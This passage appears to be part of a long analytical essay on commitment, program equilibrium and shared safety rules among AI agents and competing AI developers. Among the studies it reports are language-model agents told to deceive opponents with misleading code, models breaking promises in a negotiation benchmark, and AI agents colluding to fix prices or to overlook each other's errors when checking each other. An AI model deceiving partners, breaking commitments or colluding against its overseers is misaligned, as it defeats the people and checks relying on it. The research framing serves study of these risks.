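This is the condition for tit-for-tat in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the weight on the next round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain why the two conditions match in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running the other program is like looking at what it did last round, and cooperating without running it is like being in the first round. Two agents that meet only once can therefore get the benefit of reciprocity. The argument depends on a program being unable to tell whether it is in a simulation, since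 a program that could tell would cooperate there and defect in the real game.

Simulation gets harder with more players. With three players, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.9 when ε, the chance of cooperating outright, is 5%, so the number of simulations keeps growing. With six players, each program would have to cooperate outright more than 80% of the time to keep the average number of runs finite, which others could easily exploit. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to larger groups, but their version cannot sustain every outcome that exact copies can unless the programs share a source of randomness.

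Oesterheld proved that proof-based and simulating programs also cooperate with each other if their settings are compatible, but the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against both. Firms could therefore choose different methods and still cooperate, as long as none of them requires an exact copy.

#### From small programs to real agents

Real software is harder to analyze than these examples. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no procedure can verify the behavior of every possible program. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recounts a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

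Language models present a further difficulty, because their behavior depends on billions of numerical weights that another agent cannot read as it would read a program. Lin and colleagues address this by having the model write its policy as ordinary source code, which another model can interpret. An agent on the shared server could write twenty lines of code that control how much capacity it uses, show them to the other agent, and hand control to that code for the afternoon.

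### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that each firm runs the program it shows. Suppose both firms show the copy-only program, but either can secretly run "always defect". A firm that switches gets 5 if the other is honest and 1 if the other switches too. An honest firm gets 3 if the other is honest and 0 if the other switches. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so showing the code achieves nothing if the firms can secretly switch programs.

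In third-party attestation, someone other than the two firms confirms which program is running. The server's owner could run both programs itself. Alternatively, a security chip could compute a short fingerprint of the software on a machine and sign it with a key that the operator cannot extract. The other agent would compare this fingerprint with that of the code it has read. Changing even one character of the code changes the fingerprint, so the comparison would reveal any difference.

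An imperfect check can be enough. If the other agent defects whenever the check exposes a switched program before play starts, honesty is at least as good as cheating when the chance of exposure is at least 1/2. The calculation is the same as for agents that resemble each other, with the chance of exposure in place of similarity. If an exposed cheat also forfeits a deposit of 4, a chance of 1/4 is enough.

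Attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to work out what it will do. This is manageable for twenty lines of code but harder for a language model. A fingerprint of the model's weights and instructions can rule out a secret edit, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to an unusual request. The firm might also run a second, unattested agent on the same server, so the check has to cover every way the firm could use capacity. Both firms have to trust the checker, much as the public would have to trust outside evaluators inside AI companies.

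### Language models that write and read the code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play open-source games. They first gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs with random elements.

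That may be accurate enough to deter cheating, since with the payoffs above an agent has to catch only half of the cheats. But the programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool a language model. The test also covered only ten rounds with a harmless partner, and a program that cooperates under those conditions may still exploit a different partner or defect in a later round.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then saw the program its opponent had just used and wrote a new one, until each had written ten. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

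The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they frequently used code written mainly to mislead. Both they and the plain score-maximizers took moderate advantage of the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the types that scored best became more common. Entirely cooperative and entirely deceptive populations were both stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, plain score-maximizers displaced both other types.

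These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they may appear. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they grew simpler, often becoming variants of tit-for-tat. The agents played many rounds together, so reciprocity could explain most of the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that they assumed perfect transparency, so no agent could show one program and run another.

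### Strategies written in prose

If a language model will interpret the code anyway, the players could publish their strategies in plain English. Glass tested this with a game in which one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything, and the recipient has no say. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Glass paired each of nine strategies, as dictator, with all nine as recipient, which gave 81 decisions.

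Glass used a scoring formula in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The dictator therefore lost 0.68 points by sharing, while the recipient gained 3.43, so a strategy gained overall if sharing with five others led one more to share with it. The table shows five of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 59.1 |
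| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies took the top seven places, partly because seven of the nine strategies were conditional and only one was purely selfish. The advantage of conditional sharing also depends on the scoring, since sharing would create no overall gain if every unit were worth the same.

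Writing rules in prose avoids the fragility of exact matching, because a judge can recognize the same rule in different words. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But conditional promises can be circular. When Mirror meets Mirror, the text is consistent with both sharing or both taking, so the judge had to choose. It chose sharing, apparently because it read the strategy as cooperative in spirit. Firms relying on such a judge would want to know in advance how it settles these cases and write the answer into the rule.

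Two well-meaning strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, also punished each other, although both punish selfishness and would share with an ordinary cooperator. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because sharing with everyone rewards selfish players, while Chivalry takes from anyone who mistreats Generous. Each could read the other's rule, but the rules differed on how to treat a third party. This is a reason for a shared rule to specify whom its followers should punish as well as when they should cooperate. Glass also suggests making punishments proportionate, which would greatly reduce the losses from such disputes.

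The strategies were always genuine, as in the code experiments, because the judge acted on the published text. Glass notes that misrepresented strategies would change the results.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

A published strategy has to cover every partner in advance, but agents with a particular job to do could instead negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues studied this with CT-Bench, a board game for two players who start in one corner of a four-by-four board and get 20 points for reaching the opposite corner. Stepping on a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color, and each unused chip is worth 5 points. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help.

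In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for a certain number of the other's later steps, but nothing forces it to pay. A player that has already secured its own route therefore has a reason to break its promise. Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. Both players can finish alone on 20 of them, neither can on another 20, and only the red player can on the remaining 40.

Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

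- A code contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores zero.
- A prose contract covers the same kind of promise but consists of the negotiation itself. A judge model rereads it at every turn to decide whether it covers a move.
- A points contract gives each player a share of the points that the other gets for finishing.

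Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The table shows how many promises they broke without a contract, and the players' joint score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Score: no contract | Score: code contract | Score: prose contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% | 77% |
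| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 66% | 90% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 52% | 82% | 60% |

Code contracts raised the average score from 77% to 89%, almost entirely because of GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had the lowest scores without a contract. The contracts did not make the agents more honest. Agents with a contract still broke 29% of the promises their contract did not cover, compared with 32% without one, but they relied on such promises less often. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot and so had no promises to break, code contracts raised the average score only from 81% to 84%.

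Prose contracts did worst on the boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished 46% of the time with a prose contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a code contract. Under either kind of contract, each player covered about 1.3 of the other's squares on average but needed help with two, so the players still had to trade. With prose contracts, they proposed about half as many further deals as with code contracts. When they turned a deal down, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code contracts. So an incomplete contract can be worse than no contract if the parties treat it as complete.

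The models are not the most capable of 2026, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per condition. No model faced a different model, so the results do not show whether agents from different firms would agree on terms as easily.

### Bad bargains and threats

A device that makes a fair promise believable can also make an unfair one believable. Suppose one firm submits a program that defects 60% of the time against one particular program, which always cooperates with it, and always defects against any other. If the second firm submits that particular program, it averages 1.2 and the first firm averages 4.2. If it submits anything else, it gets at most 1. The second firm therefore does better by accepting, and the two programs form a program equilibrium, just like the fair one in which both firms get 3.

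The firm that commits first can therefore gain a great deal, which gives both firms a reason to commit early, perhaps before they understand the situation. If both commit to lopsided demands at the same time, they may end up with 1 each. Commitment can also make threats believable. If an agent threatens to crash the server unless another agent pays, the threat may not be believable if the crash would hurt both of them, but it becomes believable if a program will carry it out automatically.

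*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a related danger in bargaining. People often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Human negotiators with exactly the right preferences are hard to find, but a firm may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If every firm chooses a stubborn agent, deals that would have benefited everyone may fail.

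The CT-Bench agents often struck unequal bargains when they negotiated over points. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of points contracts gave points to only one side. The player that spoke first got about 60% of the points even on boards where neither player was in a stronger position. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions, and 5.1 when they could not. An agent can make its promises believable by being open about its rule, but it can get a worse deal if it also reveals how badly it needs one.

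Scores were more even with code contracts about squares. The weaker player's score rose by 68% while the stronger player's barely changed, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. On these boards, only 6% of games ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone.

An agent can protect itself from a bad bargain by committing in advance to refuse it. For example, a program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will cooperate defects against one that defects 60% of the time. Oesterheld notes that no reply to the proof-based program does better than mutual cooperation, so a firm that knows it will face one has no reason to demand more. This works only if the other firm can see the commitment to refuse before making its own commitment. If both firms adopt a rule before either knows which will be in the stronger position, they have much less reason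 to rush to commit first. Attesters can also decline to certify programs that threaten harm, as courts decline to enforce a contract to commit a crime. Contracts can include an end date or a procedure for renegotiation, although each exit makes the promise a little less binding.

### Collusion against the public

Agents may also make promises to each other that nobody else wants them to keep. Two sellers' agents might use readable code to keep prices high, and agents assigned to check each other's work might agree to overlook each other's mistakes. For the agents, this is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so the same devices support it.

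*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines how much programs need to know about each other for this to happen. Full access to the code is an extreme case. In practice, an agent might know only that its partner belongs to the same model family, or be able to ask it a few questions. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more cooperation was stable when programs had more information about each other, and cooperation also became more common when successful programs spread through a population. The researchers conclude that controlling what agents can learn about one another matters for any safety method in which agents check each other.

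Hiding agents' code from one another would not be enough to prevent collusion. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price just by setting prices repeatedly, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Hiding the code would also prevent useful commitments, such as keeping to a limit on a shared server.

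It makes more sense to decide case by case who can see what. Agents that share a server need to know that the others will keep to their limits, but an agent that reviews another's work doesn't need to know how that agent would respond to a favor. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams can also inspect readable code, so an agreement to fix prices written into it would be evidence of price fixing. An attester could examine the whole program and tell the other agent only that the program will stay within its limit. The other agent would then have a reason to trust that promise without learning anything else it could use to collude.

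## What rules could competing AI developers share?

Like AI agents, competing developers can use contracts, deposits and outside checkers to commit to a rule, but they first have to choose one worth committing to. The choice depends on why they would cut corners on safety, which researchers have studied with mathematical models of a race between developers.

### Why a race makes developers less careful

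*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, teams differ widely in skill, so cutting corners gains them little.

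Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes its own AI riskier in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

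se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Safety falls as the number of competing teams grows, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the risks of its own AI. The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Six teams, e = 1 | Six teams, e = 0.5 |
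|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 71% | 51% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 72% | 50% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because some teams learn from it that they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, how carefully the leader acts depends on its lead over the second team, and a close rival forces it to take fewer precautions.

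Adding teams usually raises the risk of a disaster, but it can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The few weak teams that gamble then seldom win against a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.7% with six.

These results are not a reason for developers to keep their safety work secret. In the model, the danger comes from teams knowing how far each has got, while developers in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals are taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement requires. In practice, developers may find it hard to reveal their precautions without revealing their progress, since a test for dangerous abilities also shows how capable an AI system is.

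Racing leaves even the competing teams worse off. If six teams know nobody's capability, each wins one time in six, whether they all take full precautions or all choose a safety level of s = 1/3. If each team also considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), all six would be three times better off under a rule of full safety. But if they all followed that rule, a team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would gain ε/2 from a better chance of winning and lose only ε/6 from the added risk of disaster. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the rule needs a penalty for breaking it.

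#### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studied which sanctions work best. In its model, two developers advance in rounds towards a prize. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, for example at speed 1.5. The first to finish takes the prize, and the two share it if they tie. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

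The table shows each developer's average payoff per round when the prize is worth 100 times the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach it. It leaves out the small amounts that developers gain or lose each round.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe: its payoff | One unsafe: the safe one's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
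| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

If the risk is below one-third, both developers do better without precautions. Between one-third and two-thirds, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above two-thirds, they are in an assurance game, because neither wants to be unsafe if the other is safe.

Sanctioning every developer that skips precautions can help when the risk is 50%, but it makes both developers worse off when the risk is 20%. Han and colleagues considered a voluntary alternative, in which developers may promise to be safe and only those that break the promise are penalized. The other developer or an outside institution imposes the penalty, which slows down the developer that broke its promise.

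In a simulation, 100 developers tended to copy whoever did best. When risk was low, most openly refused to promise to take precautions, and took none. When risk was high, most took precautions without promising to. In much of the range between, the most successful developers promised, kept their word with partners that also promised, and punished partners that cheated. They took no precautions with partners that refused to promise.

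This last habit makes the promise attractive. At 50% risk, a developer that refuses to promise cannot get 75 by exploiting a safe rival, because its rival will be unsafe too. It gets 37.5, compared with 50 if both promise and keep their word. A developer that promises and cheats would still get 75, so the penalty must exceed 25.

Imposing the penalty also must not slow the punisher too much. In one version, punishment cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher ahead. When punishment slows both by the same amount, the punisher stops and some cheaters survive.

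Han and colleagues' conclusion about low risks is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. At a 20% risk of disaster, developers do better without precautions only because skipping them cuts development time by a third. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than about two-thirds of the prize's value, precautions would be better overall.

The simulation also includes only pairs of developers, so it leaves out the harm that retaliating against one developer does to the others in a larger group. Han and colleagues leave the study of promises among larger groups to future work.

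### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, took a more general approach. A developer gets a if both it and its rival develop responsibly, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will do so with probability p, responsible development is the better choice when

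pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Changing any of these terms can make cooperation more likely. In the assurance game from the first section, a is 3, b is 0, and c and d are both 2, so a developer has to be 67% sure that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself. The table shows how this threshold moves when one payoff at a time changes by 1.

| Factor | Change | Trust needed | What might bring it about |
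|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 67% | Evidence that the rival is taking precautions |
| Shared upside | a rises to 4 | 50% | Customers pay more once the whole industry is safer |
| Low exposure | b rises to 1 | 50% | Customers stay with a developer that waits alone |
| Low advantage | c falls to 1 | 50% | A fine for releasing while the rival waits |
| Shared downside | d falls to 1 | 50% | Liability for harm when both release too early |

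A fine of 1 for any early release lowers both c and d, which reduces the trust needed to 33%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough until a exceeds c.

The factors are connected, since a developer that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to trust it. Trust can then grow or collapse as each developer reacts to the other. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading developers are closely matched, because cheating then brings a larger advantage. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same result when capabilities are public.

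Sanctions need someone able to impose them. Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at self-regulation, the nuclear industry's inspection body and the chemical industry's safety program. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. This may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its work and penalize offenders.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real developers invest in safety to varying degrees rather than simply cooperating or defecting, may neglect it without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. Being first may not be much of an advantage, because followers can learn from the leader's mistakes and spend less on research. If the race has no definite end, developers will interact repeatedly and can reward or punish one another, which the single-round table leaves out. The models are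 therefore more useful for showing the direction of an incentive's effect than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

### Four forms of rule

Developers and researchers have proposed several kinds of rule, which differ most in how they respond to a careless rival.

| Rule | In brief | What its follower does when a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | If our model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place | Keeps its safeguards |
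| Matching promise | We will pause if the others do | Does not pause |
| Stop-and-assist promise | If a careful rival is close to the goal, we will stop competing and help it | Keeps competing |
| Relaxing clause | If a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, we may weaken ours | May weaken its safeguards |

#### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of an if-then commitment, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot do both, it must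 not deploy or keep the model.

The rule requires little of developers until a model approaches the trigger, so people who expect that to happen soon and people who think it never will can agree on it. Developers can also work out which safeguards they will need and start building them early. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them. These benefits depend on a test that can detect when a model has reached the trigger.

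A developer can follow an if-then commitment alone, but the rule is much easier to keep if its rivals have the same one. Suppose the leader's model reaches the trigger in January and the safeguards take three months, so the leader releases it in April. If a rival's model reaches the same trigger in February, the rival releases it that month, two months before the leader, unless it has the same rule. If it does, and its safeguards also take three months, it releases in May, a month after the leader.

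According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI similarly wants all leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage.

#### Matching promises

A developer that says "we will pause if the others do" cannot lose by pausing alone. The successful developers in Han and colleagues' simulation followed a similar rule. Such a rule suits both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game if each developer can check what the others are doing and a penalty deters cheating where a developer would gain by it.

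As with the agents' conditional commitments, the weakness is that all six developers could make and keep this promise without any of them pausing. Promising to pause "if all the others do" gives each developer a veto, while "if most of the others do" leaves room for a few to stay out. It is hard to hold a developer to a promise that doesn't specify how many others must pause.

#### Promises to stop and assist

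OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. Askell and colleagues quote its commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does.

Such a promise could help a great deal in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of its closest rival. If the second team joins the leader, the third team becomes the closest rival, and the leader's average lead doubles. The promise also gives a leader a reason to show that it is careful, since its rivals will then help it.

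The developer making the promise also judges whether its conditions hold. It has to decide that a competitor shares the right values and is close to success, just when it has the most to lose by admitting this. Two developers could sincerely make the same promise and each conclude that the other is not careful enough to deserve help. Outside judges and a list of tests would make the promise firmer, but the judges would still have to decide what counts as good values.

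#### A clause that can carry everyone down

The clause that relaxes requirements is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what the company must do when its models reach dangerous levels of capability. The framework also contains strict if-then commitments. For example, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

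The clause applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI summed it up in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* with the words "we may adjust our requirements". It first has to confirm rigorously that the release has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it

- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
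- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, but there is a reasonable case for it. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may inconvenience its customers without preventing many crimes. The clause also reduces what Askell and colleagues call exposure, because a careful developer knows it will lose less if its rivals are not careful. That may make it more willing to set high standards.

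The clause is still a shared rule if several developers adopt it, and it can lower everyone's standards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and five developers with this clause have safeguards at 90. A sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 50. Each of the five may now lower its safeguards to 51 if it judges that this would barely change the overall risk. The least careful developer would then have set the standard for the whole industry, even though the other five all followed the rule.

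The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each developer judges only its own step. Suppose the sixth developer's release creates 10 units of risk and each of the other five would add 1 unit by relaxing. The first to relax raises the total by 10%, which it might not consider meaningful. Each later increase is a smaller percentage, down to 7% when the last developer raises the total from 14 to 15, but together the five raise the risk by half.

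In theory the fall stops at 51, since a developer has to stay above the rival it is responding to. But safeguards are hard to compare, and developers may overrate their own. A developer that aims for 51 may end up at 48. A rival that notices can aim for 49, overrate itself by the same amount and end up at 46, and the fall can continue in the same way.

The harm from relaxing safeguards also depends on the type of risk. A criminal who already has one dangerous model may gain little from a second. But if the risk is that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, each badly safeguarded model adds to that risk.

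Developers could limit the damage by measuring the combined effect of all their adjustments, or by setting a minimum standard that applies regardless of what rivals do. They could also reverse the clause, so that a developer has to strengthen its safeguards when several rivals strengthen theirs.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. The clause permits weaker safeguards without requiring them, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements that slow the company's releases.

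### An assurance contract for six developers

Matching promises don't specify who moves first or how many developers are enough. An assurance contract resolves both questions because it binds signers only once a stated number have signed.

Suppose that each developer that pauses loses 2, and that each pause gives each of the six developers, including the one pausing, a benefit of 1. If four pause, each of them gets 4 − 2 = 2, and each of the other two gets 4.

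| Developers that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | – |

Without a contract, the six developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer always loses 1 by pausing, because its own pause lowers its payoff by 2 and adds back only 1. So nobody pauses and everyone gets 0, although each would get 4 if all six paused.

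Now suppose the developers can sign a contract that takes effect once four of them have signed. A developer loses nothing by signing early, because the contract does not bind it until three others have signed. If exactly three others have signed, its signature brings the contract into force and raises its payoff from 0 to 2. If four others have signed, it would get 3 by joining them and 4 by staying out. So four developers sign and two stay out.

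The contract does not determine which two developers stay out, and each developer would rather be one of them. If they sign in a fixed public order, the first two can refuse, and the other four have no better choice than to sign. If they all decide at once without coordinating, the only stable outcome in which they all choose at random is for each to sign with a probability of about 72%. The contract then falls short of four signatures about 21% of the time.

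A contract that takes effect only if all six developers sign eliminates free riding. If the other five have signed, the last developer gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the last developer's signature makes no difference. So no developer can do worse by signing than by refusing, however little it trusts the rest.

But the contract also gives every developer a veto. A developer that gains more from racing than from a general pause can block the contract for the other five, and even one that wants the pause can hold out for better terms. Its signature is worth 4 to each of the others, so it could demand almost 4 from each. A threshold of five is a compromise, because the contract then takes effect if one developer refuses, but not if two do. With one refusal, the five signers get 3 each and the outsider gets 5.

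Developers still have an incentive to cheat after signing the contract. A developer that secretly breaks it saves 2 and loses only the 1 that its own pause was worth to it, for a net gain of 1. If punishment is certain, a penalty of more than 1 is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is only one-half, the penalty has to exceed 2. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree to in such a contract.

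Real developers would not have equal payoffs. A leader may lose more from a pause than a developer that is far behind, which might welcome the chance to catch up. The benefit may also depend on which developers pause, not just how many. A pause by four minor developers would achieve little if the two most advanced stayed out. A contract could therefore require particular signers as well as a minimum number, but each required signer could then veto it.

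### The case against shared rules

A shared rule can be a mistake even if everyone follows it. Models that could help an attacker can also help protect computer systems or find new medicines, so a pause delays those benefits too. In the contract example, the cost of 2 covers only what developers lose. If the public also lost 3 from delayed benefits in each pause, and its risk fell by only 2, the contract would benefit the developers but leave the public worse off.

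It is often hard to know in advance whether the risk justifies the delay. Han and colleagues point out that regulators may not understand a new technology's effects until people use it widely, when it is hard to control. They conclude that developers should be free to refuse a safety promise where the risk is low. This conclusion is less persuasive where a mistake would be irreversible or would mainly harm people with no say in the decision. An if-then commitment handles the uncertainty better than a general pause because it delays only models that reach the trigger.

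#### Rivals outside the agreement

A pause may also help developers that do not take part. Suppose four of the six developers pause, and the two outsiders use the time to catch up and release riskier models. If each outsider cancels the benefit of one pause, the four signers get 2 − 2 = 0. If the outsiders do more damage, the signers would have been better off without the contract. A leading developer might also reasonably believe it is more careful than the company that would overtake it.

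This objection is strongest when an outsider is close behind and the signers' pause is long. It is weaker when the nearest outsider is years behind or depends on chips, investment or customers that the signers' governments can influence. The objection also assumes that the outsider would race at full speed anyway. If the outsider is racing partly because the leaders are, a pause might slow it down too.

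National laws cannot fully solve the problem because AI companies can often move to another country, as Askell and colleagues note. OpenAI has called for international standards to deal with collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such standards exist, careful developers can agree in advance to end a pause if a developer outside the agreement gets past a set limit. This would protect them, but if they set the limit too low, an outsider could end the agreement just by making progress.

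#### Protecting the companies already in the lead

Rules that large companies find easy to follow can keep smaller competitors out. A $10 million safety test would use 0.1% of a year's revenue at a company that makes $10 billion, but 20% at one that makes $50 million. Han and colleagues warn that heavy regulation can leave a few large firms in control of a market. If those firms also write the rules, they may choose tests that their own models pass easily.

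Safety and competition conflict here. In most cases Armstrong and colleagues consider, fewer teams mean less danger, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. A promise to stop and assist a leader has the same effect. But having fewer developers also means higher prices, less choice for customers and more power for the winner, none of which appears in the model.

Developers can reduce this conflict by limiting a shared rule to safety. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on precautions while competing on research. They contrast a race to cut safety, which harms the public, with a price war, which usually benefits it. A rule against releasing untested models leaves developers free to undercut one another on price, unlike a limit on how many models each may sell. If the rule applies only to models above a set level of capability, whoever made them, it also spares start-ups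 whose models are far below that level. A start-up that reaches the level would still need the test, but the larger companies could pay for a testing body that all developers can use on the same terms.

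## How simple can the trigger for a safety measure be?

If-then commitments and other shared safety rules need a trigger. The trigger can be a bright line, such as "training the model took more than a set amount of computation", or a standard, such as "the model poses an unacceptable risk". Anyone with the figures can check a bright line, but it will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A standard lets a developer consider everything relevant to the case, but two honest developers may disagree about the same model.

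### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a driver learns exactly what it required only when a court decides the case. Rules take more effort to write, since someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards take more effort to use, since everyone has to guess what a court will say. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

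How finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate choice from whether it is a rule or a standard, as Kaplow repeated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), so a rule can be very detailed and a standard very short.

| | Content fixed before anyone acts | Content settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Test any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Do not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
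| Detailed | Test any model that scores over 70 on a formula with 40 inputs | Weigh these 40 factors, then decide whether the risk is acceptable |

Developers release only a few frontier models a year, which favours standards on Kaplow's reasoning. But the six developers also need the trigger to help them predict one another. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer holds its model back only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will do the same. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival wants to comply, but sees a 30% chance that even a willing rival will read "unacceptable risk" loosely enough to release. The chance that the rival holds back is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so the developer releases. The agreement fails because its wording is vague, even though the developer has little doubt about its rival's good faith.

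### What happened when banks used a simple measure

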